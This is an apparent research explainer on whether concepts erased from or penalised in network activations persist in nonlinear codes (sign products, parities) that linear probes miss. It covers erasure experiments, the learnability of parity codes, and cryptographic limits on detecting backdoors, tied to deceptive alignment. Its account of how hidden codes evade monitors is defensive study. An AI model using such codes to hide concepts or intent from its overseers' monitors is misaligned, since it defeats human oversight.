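The term m has the same sign as ab, and its absolute value is the smaller of |a| and |b|. When a is 2, for instance, b = 0.5 gives m = 0.5 and b = −0.5 gives m = −0.5. When a is −2, the same two values of b give m = −0.5 and m = 0.5.

If a is symmetric around zero and independent of b, then m averages zero for every value of b, so it is uncorrelated with the concept. Linear erasure removes the term ½b but need not remove m. A reader with access to the sign of a can still recover the sign of b from m, and can recover the exact value of b when b is smaller than a in magnitude.

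The same kind of term explains why random neurons can make an XOR linearly readable. If the concept is the product ab, the neuron lets a linear probe read it, but if the concept is b alone, the product is a second copy of b that linear probes cannot read.

A layer has many neurons, which give a different weights. Proposition 3 of the paper describes what happens when the next linear layer combines their m terms. Suppose each neuron multiplies a by a random weight s from a standard normal distribution, and the next layer weights the neuron's output by the same s. The average is then

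E[s · m(sa, b)] = a · erf(b / (√2 |a|)) ≈ ab / √(πa²/2 + b²)

where erf is the error function, a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1. The approximation is within 12%. When b is much smaller than a, the result is about 0.8b with the sign reversed whenever a is negative. Combining neurons therefore gives a smooth code that preserves the size of b as well as its sign.

### What Proposition 4 and Lemma 1 prove

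Proposition 4 describes the form that a surviving code must take. The network's inputs are the concept Z and some task features. Z is symmetric around zero and independent of those features, and an erasure has just removed the direction along which the activation h covaries with Z. Write h as the sum of h_even, which does not change when Z changes sign, and h_odd, which reverses. Then:

- h_even depends on Z only through its absolute value, so it carries no information about the sign of Z.
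- h_odd has zero covariance with Z. The erasure ensures this for h as a whole and symmetry ensures it for h_even, so it must hold for the rest.
- If the network consists of ReLU layers without added constants, h_odd equals Z·g, where g depends on the direction of the input vector but not on its length or on the sign of Z. In addition, E[Z²g] = 0.

The last condition forces the concept to mix with other features. If g did not depend on them, it would be a constant, and E[Z²g] = 0 would make that constant zero. So if the sign of Z survives, it is multiplied by a factor that varies with the task features. Attention and smooth activations such as GELU do not satisfy the condition on the network, so a code in a transformer need not have this exact form.

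Lemma 1 shows why a linear output layer cannot use the code. Suppose the network predicts the answer perfectly except for a missing term βZ, and that training minimises half the squared error. The average error for a given input is then −βZ. If the output layer starts to add w·h_odd to its prediction, for any weights w, the loss initially changes at the rate

E[−βZ (w·h_odd)] = −β w·E[Z h_odd] = 0

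The expectation is zero because h_odd has no covariance with Z. The output layer cannot lower the loss by reading the code, whatever its weights.

This also explains why a nonlinear code develops slowly. A linear encoding regrows at once because the later layers can already decode it. A stronger nonlinear code lowers the loss only if a later layer can decode it, and a decoder helps only if the code is strong enough. Both start weak, and training has to improve them together.

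### What frequent refitting does

Fel and colleagues tested this in a network with six task features and one concept as inputs, two residual MLP blocks, and a linear output. After training the network normally, they erased the concept between the two blocks and continued training for 6,000 steps. They recomputed the erased direction at regular intervals so that it followed the concept.

The experiment had two versions. One compared several refitting intervals but used a single random seed. The other used five seeds but only one interval, 20 steps. In the table, R² is the share of the concept's variance that a probe can predict, from 0 to 1.

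| | Refits every 10 steps or fewer, one seed | Refits every 20 steps, five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R² | At most 0.014 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Small neural network as probe, R² | 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Task accuracy just after a new erasure | 0.80 | About 0.79 |
| Best possible accuracy | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Best accuracy without the concept | 0.652 | 0.608 |

Accuracy just after a new erasure shows whether the network still depends on a linear encoding. In both versions, this accuracy was close to the best possible and far above what a network could achieve without the concept, so the network was using the concept almost fully, through a code that linear erasure did not remove. The linear probe did somewhat better with refits every 20 steps because the researchers measured it just before each refit, when a partial linear encoding had grown back.

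The two versions differ on where the change happens. With one seed, refits every 20 steps or more led to a linear encoding that a linear probe recovered with an R² of 0.90 to 0.93. A new erasure then cut accuracy to about 0.50, because it also removed task features that shared the direction. With five seeds, the networks also rebuilt a linear encoding at first, but switched to the nonlinear code after 600 to 800 steps. The tasks were slightly different, since their best possible accuracies differ. The results therefore give strong support for the nonlinear code in this small network, but not for a boundary between 10 and 20 steps.

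The nonlinear code was already present before training. In untrained networks, a small neural network could predict the concept after the erasure with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. During training with frequent refits, the code grew from about 8% to 27% of the activation's typical size, and the next block learned to decode it. Without refits, the code shrank to 5% or 6%, since the network could use the rebuilt linear encoding instead.

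So a nonlinear probe's success does not show that training has moved a concept, because the probe could have succeeded before training too. Accuracy after a new erasure is better evidence, provided one knows how well a model could do without the concept. This is easy to calculate for the small network but unknown for most behaviours of a language model.

### Without a nonlinear layer, the code is useless

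Fel and colleagues then removed the block after the erasure, so that a linear output read the activation directly. With refits every 10 steps, the code remained, and a small neural network read it with an R² of 0.93. But the main network's task accuracy fell to chance (0.50).

The inability to read the code explains only part of this drop, because the task features alone would have allowed an accuracy of 0.652. The rest came from the repeated refits, which also removed part of the task features each time. After enough rounds, the output was nearly the same for every input.

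The last layer of a language model is similar to this linear output because the unembedding is also linear, although the choice of the highest-scoring token can still depend on the concept. If the monitor is at a middle layer, many nonlinear blocks come after it, and any of them could decode a product.

The small network's result doesn't settle whether large language models develop such codes under training pressure. In the harmfulness runs, a nonlinear probe did little better than a refitted linear one, even when the probe used in training was refitted after every update. This is encouraging for linear monitors, but the runs did not reproduce the conditions that produced the code in the small network. They lowered the probe's scores instead of deleting a direction, and the models could reduce the penalty by giving less harmful answers.

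### Erasing a concept at every layer

If later layers can restore a concept, one response is to erase it again at each of them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al.) calls this concept scrubbing. It places an eraser before every transformer block and fits each one on activations that the earlier erasers have edited.

They scrubbed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from seven language models. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to measure the loss. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. As a control, they removed random directions, the same number as LEACE removed.

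| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Parts of speech scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, but the size of the effect probably overstates that reliance. After the edits, three of the four Pythia models had a higher loss than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequency alone. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that baseline, so the edits must have disrupted other computations too. The random control does not rule this out, because random directions may carry much less useful information than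 the ones LEACE removes.

SAL, an older erasure method that ignores correlations between coordinates, raised the loss more in every model, to between 3.16 and 4.69. According to the paper, an experiment using only SAL would have overestimated the effect of parts of speech.

Concept scrubbing left the models' weights unchanged, so it tested what the models relied on, not whether training could find a way around the erasers. Belrose and colleagues left open whether training could do this by encoding the concept nonlinearly. The small network of Fel and colleagues shows that this is possible with one erasure between two blocks. With an eraser before every block, each block would have to decode the concept and use it before the next erasure. A single MLP can do this for a simple product, but gradient descent might not find such a solution in a language model.

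### Recovery in later layers without more training

A model can also restore a concept with the weights it already has. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), then trained new probes on all later layers. After removal from any of the first seven layers, these probes were only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than on the unedited model. Recovery was weaker after removal from higher layers.

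The model's input included the words in this test, so later layers could have recovered the part of speech from the identity of the word, which the erasure did not target. They may also have amplified a trace that INLP, an imperfect eraser, left behind.

LEACE gives a cleaner test of whether the model needs the concept at a given layer. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT, the model's predictions of missing words changed only slightly for layers up to the eighth. The largest drop came from erasure at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removes far more dimensions than LEACE, so much of that effect may be unrelated damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) supports this concern, reporting that LEACE and a method that removes the differences between class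 means passed control tests in two settings, while INLP did not.

Early erasure has only a small effect. This could be because later layers restore the concept, or because the model has little use for parts of speech at those layers.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found a related form of recovery in language models. When the researchers disabled a whole attention layer, another layer often compensated for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

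This self-repair is a change in how layers affect the output, so it does not show that a particular concept became linearly readable again. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. If an earlier layer stops raising that score, a late layer may lower it less, which would offset some of the loss without recovering any information. Still, because of self-repair, a model may keep using a concept after one layer stops contributing it.

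### Concepts held at other tokens

A transformer can also bring back a concept through attention. If an edit removes the concept only at the last token, a later attention head can copy it from an earlier token. Fel and colleagues mention this route in their analysis of residual networks and add that their theory doesn't rule out a model distributing a concept across layers or tokens, but they did not measure either.

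Splitting a concept across tokens could defeat nonlinear probes as well. Suppose the concept is again the product of the two signs a and b from the four-point example, but b now sits at an earlier token than a. Every probe that reads one token at a time then fails, and averaging the scores of such probes does not help. The model could still use the concept if attention copied b to the later token and an MLP multiplied the two signs. A monitor would have to read both tokens together to detect the concept before then.

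Spreading a concept across layers is more limited. By the data processing inequality, if a later layer carries information about the prompt, all the earlier layers must have carried it too, somewhere among the tokens, though its form and position can change between layers. One factor of a product could enter the residual stream at layer 5 and the other at layer 12, but the activations at layer 5 would still contain the information used to compute the second factor.

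### Which probe reads which encoding?

The table matches each encoding to the simplest monitor that can read it.

| Where the concept is | Monitor that can read it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer, new direction | Refitted linear probe | Measured in language and vision models |
| Same layer, product with another feature | Nonlinear probe, or a linear probe after a layer that decodes the product | Measured in small networks; DINOv2 shows information in the covariances |
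| Another token | Probe at that token | Possible through attention |
| Split between tokens | Nonlinear probe that reads the tokens together | Theoretical example |

Linear probes at several depths can detect some information that would otherwise require a nonlinear probe. If a linear probe fails at layer 9 but a refitted one succeeds at layer 11, the information must have been present at layer 9, either in nonlinear form or at another token. This result has an advantage over a nonlinear probe's success at layer 9, because the model's own layers did the decoding rather than the probe.

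In the small network, a linear probe after the second block would also have detected the concept. The network's output is a weighted sum of the activations there, and that output could not have reached an accuracy of 0.80 without varying with the concept.

But later layers do not always produce a linear copy. In the earlier network that multiplies a, b and x, the answer depends on ab even though linear probes cannot read ab at any layer. A probe near the output also leaves fewer layers in which to intervene, and using several probes raises more false alarms than using one. With ten layers and a 1% false-alarm rate at each, up to 10% of harmless inputs could trigger at least one probe, so a developer would have to set the thresholds jointly.

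## How complex can a hidden code become?

A hidden code can combine many variables. A few neurons can multiply several signs together, but a monitor that does not know which signs to multiply may have to try billions of combinations. Training also has to find the code, which gets much harder as the number of signs grows, unless simpler parts of the code are already useful. In circuits built with cryptography, detecting a concept can be infeasible even for someone with a complete description of the circuit.

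### From two signs to k

Suppose a layer holds k independent signs b₁, …, b_k, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the concept is their product:

Z = b₁b₂…b_k

This product is called the parity of the signs because it depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. The four-point example is the case k = 2. A network could hide a concept Z behind three signs by storing the product Za₁a₂ next to two task features a₁ and a₂. Multiplying the three stored numbers gives Z back, because the square of a sign is 1.

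No polynomial of degree below k correlates with Z. Every power of a sign equals either 1 or the sign itself, so such a polynomial is a weighted sum of products of fewer than k different signs. Each of these products leaves out at least one sign, say b_j. Multiplying the product by Z gives an expression that contains b_j exactly once. Since b_j averages zero whatever the other signs are, the whole expression averages zero.

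The average of each such product is therefore the same for Z = +1 and Z = −1. A probe that can multiply up to k − 1 coordinates is a linear probe on a longer list of numbers, so by the theorem about equal means it cannot beat a constant guess under a convex loss. This is still true if the network mixes the signs across coordinates with a matrix, because that doesn't change a polynomial's degree.

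Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a related result in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. It can compute the parity of k inputs without error only if at least one of its features depends on all k inputs.

Their result concerns perfect accuracy, and a simpler rule can come close to that. For three signs a, b and c, take the rule that answers +1 when

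1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc < 0

This rule uses only pairwise products, yet it gives the correct parity for seven of the eight combinations. Its score on the eighth, where all three signs are positive, is so far off that training with log loss would not find the rule.

The signs also have to be balanced. If each of three independent signs has an average of 0.2 instead of 0, any one of them has a correlation of about 0.04 with their product. A linear probe could detect that correlation given a few thousand examples. With two signs the correlation would be 0.2, so adding signs weakens it.

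### How much does a monitor have to search?

An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million pairs of coordinates, 11 billion triples and 12 trillion sets of four. By Cover's theorem, a probe with a separate weight for every triple could fit half of all possible labellings of 23 billion examples. It would need far more labelled examples than that before a good training score was evidence of a real pattern.

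Far fewer examples are enough to determine the answer in principle. Suppose the concept is the parity of three coordinates, each a random sign. A wrong triple matches each label half the time, so after 50 examples the expected number of wrong triples that match every label is about 0.00001. But finding the right triple may mean checking billions of them. For this reason, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, describe sparse parity as statistically easy but computationally hard.

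The search is hard because a triple that contains two of the right signs has zero correlation with the label, just like a triple that contains none. This defeats statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that training with approximate gradients belongs to this class, because a gradient is an average.

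An algorithm that uses individual examples can do better. If every label is correct, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which signs belong to the product, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. Even a few wrong labels break this method. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that learning a sparse parity from noisy labels takes a number of steps that grows as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent proportional to k. Some cryptographic schemes rely on that belief.

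### A few neurons can do the multiplication

The network's side of the problem looks much easier. With s = a + b + c, three ReLU neurons compute the parity of three signs:

−1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) = abc

The sum s can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the formula gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 for these values. In general, k neurons are enough for k signs, because the parity depends only on the sum of the signs. Fel and colleagues cite a result by Rolnick and Tegmark that multiplying n ordinary numbers, rather than signs, takes on the order of 2ⁿ units in a single hidden layer, but only on the order of n in a deep network.

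The network has to do this twice, once to write the code and again in a later layer to decode it. Errors also build up, because misreading one sign reverses the product. If the decoder misreads each sign independently 1% of the time, the product of k signs is correct with probability ½ + ½(0.98)ᵏ, which is 97% for three signs, 91% for ten and 57% for a hundred.

### How does training find a parity?

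Gradient descent may not find these neurons, even though they are easy to write down. A neuron with d inputs typically starts with random weights of magnitude about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 inputs. When the target is the parity of k of the inputs, the gradient on the weight of a relevant input is roughly proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other k − 1. With 4,096 inputs, the magnitude of that product is about 1/64 for k = 2, 1/4,096 for k = 3 and 1/262,144 for k = 4.

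On an irrelevant input, the signal is about d times weaker still. Training can use this difference, and Barak and colleagues showed that it does in small networks. They trained two-layer networks, transformers and other architectures on parities of two to four signs among 10 to 30 inputs. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in each setting reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps, although a few settings needed larger batches.

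In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. A random search would have succeeded early in some of a million runs, but none did, so the networks were not finding the answer by luck. The weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily while accuracy stayed flat. A model could likewise be partway to a working code before its behaviour or loss changed detectably.

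The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent that was proportional to k and increased on larger problems. In these experiments, a network had to learn a parity of its inputs, which is simpler than learning to write and read a hidden code at the same time.

### Leap complexity

Training can be much faster if the target also contains simpler terms. For example, a network can learn z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ faster than z₁z₂z₃ alone because it can learn the terms one at a time. It learns z₁ first, because a single input gives a strong signal. Once a neuron has a large weight on z₁, the signal for z₂ no longer has to pass through a tiny random weight, so the network can learn z₁z₂ and then z₁z₂z₃.

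In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure this with a function's leap complexity. They write the function as a sum of products of signs and add the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product brings in, in the order that makes this number smallest. The staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 1, while z₁z₂z₃ alone has leap 3.

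They conjecture that a function with leap L takes on the order of d^(L−1) training steps to learn, or d steps if L is 1. The table gives this estimate for three functions with the same highest degree.

| Target | Leap | Order of training steps | For d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d² | 17 million |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d | 4,096 |

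The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it only indicates how far apart the three cases are. Kernel methods, whose features are fixed in advance, do not benefit from the intermediate terms and need on the order of d⁶ examples in every row.

Only parts of this picture have been proved. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) covers very wide two-layer networks in which each neuron contributes a small share of the output. The inputs are random signs, training uses each example once, and the target depends on a fixed number of inputs. If such a network can learn the target from a number of examples proportional to d, the target must have the merged-staircase property, which means a leap of at most 1. The converse holds for almost all choices of the target's coefficients, but fails for some symmetric ones.

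For larger leaps, the 2023 paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, layer-by-layer training and limits on the size of the weights, and it covers certain sums of nested products. The paper also proves that, when the inputs are ±1, an algorithm restricted to noisy correlations between the label and chosen functions needs on the order of d^L queries. This lower bound does not strictly apply to ordinary gradient descent, which processes individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns against reading such bounds as limits on all computation.

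### When the barrier is lower

Other training procedures can avoid some of these limits. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that the leap limits apply to training that uses each example only once, and that using a batch twice avoids them for many functions. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), reusing a batch acts like applying a nonlinear function to the label. This can expose simpler structure when the label takes many values, but it cannot help with a pure parity. A parity's label is always +1 or −1, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

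Correlated examples can make even parities easier to learn. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) finds that gradient descent efficiently learns functions of k inputs when successive examples form a random walk. If only one input changes sign from one example to the next and the label changes too, the label must depend on that input.

The steps by which a network learns a product need not be shorter versions of that product. For example, the function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the merged-staircase property because the single terms already show which four inputs matter. This exception is the most relevant one for hidden codes, because a hidden code would probably combine the concept with features that the task already uses. The network would then already have large weights on those features, so it would not have to search for them among thousands of coordinates.

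A monitor can also remove the intermediate steps towards a complex code. If training keeps penalising every linear and pairwise encoding of the concept, a low-degree partial code no longer lowers the loss, so the network would have to build a three-way code all at once. The theorems of Abbe and colleagues make this plausible but do not prove it, because they cover fixed targets without such penalties.

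Fel and colleagues provide some evidence that the simplest nonlinear code has an advantage from the start. A ReLU neuron without an added constant outputs half its weighted input plus half the absolute value of that input. The absolute value stays the same when every input changes sign, so it contains only products of an even number of signs. One layer of these neurons therefore supplies the degree-two code even before training, but no products of three signs. Those require another layer or added constants, and when the researchers allowed constants, the trained networks made almost no use of them.

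The code that emerged in their small network was simple. A formula in which the concept multiplies weighted sums of the task features, scaled by the length of the input vector, explained 92% to 94% of its variance. But the erasures in that experiment removed only linear encodings, so a code more complex than a pairwise product would have had no advantage. Fel and colleagues note that their analysis does not rule out codes that combine the concept with several features.

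### Detection with unlimited and limited computation

Trying every triple would eventually find a three-way parity. For some functions, a detector exists but no feasible amount of computation can find or run it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about backdoors, hidden changes that make a function behave differently on a trigger input:

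1. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance draws a trigger input from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

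The defender receives a complete description of a function and one input, and can draw as many more examples as it has time for. It can therefore compute every intermediate value, as a monitor with access to all activations could, but it does not know what the original function would have output. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases indistinguishable.

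A defender with unlimited computation can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the function class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For linear probes with a constant term, it is d + 1.

The defender wins by relearning the function it received. It draws about 1/(5ε) examples labelled by that function, few enough that they probably include no input on which f and f* differ. It learns a new function from these examples and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Rare backdoors are easier to catch because they contaminate fewer samples. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would only cover backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

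Even with realistic limits on computation, the defender can win if an efficient algorithm can learn functions in the class. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss against polynomial-size Boolean circuits, whose size grows no faster than some power of the number of input bits. The proof makes two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable.

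In that proof, f* differs from f on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Since the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially in n, a defender with unlimited computation would almost always win. The defender has all the information needed to detect the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. The paper also cites earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that an efficient inspection of the model alone cannot detect.

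The theorem covers every efficient monitor, linear or not, but only for circuits that someone has deliberately scrambled. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. It is still unknown whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

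### Doesn't the monitor already have the decoder?

Any later layers that use a hidden concept already contain a decoder for it, so a developer who has the weights does not need to find one from scratch. For a three-way parity, the weights of the three neurons in the formula above show which directions to combine, so the developer does not need to search 11 billion triples. This is a strong reply to the argument that finding a decoder would take too much computation, because training has already produced one.

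But the developer still has to recognise which computation is the decoder, and a large language model has hundreds of thousands of unlabelled MLP neurons. With labelled examples of the concept, the developer could test which later neurons respond to it, but such examples may not exist for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The network may also decode the concept in the same step that uses it, so that no single neuron represents the concept.

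Backdoors are easy to detect in some kinds of function. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. Christiano and colleagues show that, when inputs, including the trigger, are uniformly random, a defender can detect a backdoor by counting the tests. Suppose the original and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The backdoor also affects every input that gets the same results as the trigger on both trees' tests, so the two trees must apply at least 40 tests to the trigger between them. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching an endpoint after 20 or more tests. The original tree therefore almost certainly applies fewer than 20 tests to the trigger, which leaves more than 20 for the backdoored tree.

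This defence examines how the function computes its answer, without needing to learn the function. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. Looking for a decoder in a network's weights would be another example.

A similar check fails for other functions. It looks for gates in a Boolean formula that, on the trigger, receive a combination of inputs they almost never receive otherwise. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample by Thomas Read, a formula whose output differs from that of a much simpler one on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, each gate receives every possible combination at least one time in eight, so no gate receives anything unusual on the trigger. An equivalent formula, however, contains a part that switches on for only two inputs, one of which is the trigger. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the computation before the suspicious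 part becomes detectable, and there is no general method for doing that.

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and differently when it detects that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because such behaviour would arise from training and would not have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. ARC's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that this limits what the results can show about deceptive alignment.

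Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the whole training process and its data. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who knew the secret key behind the original circuit could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training records might similarly help a defender detect a trigger in a neural network, and they call for research on versions of the game that give the defender these records.
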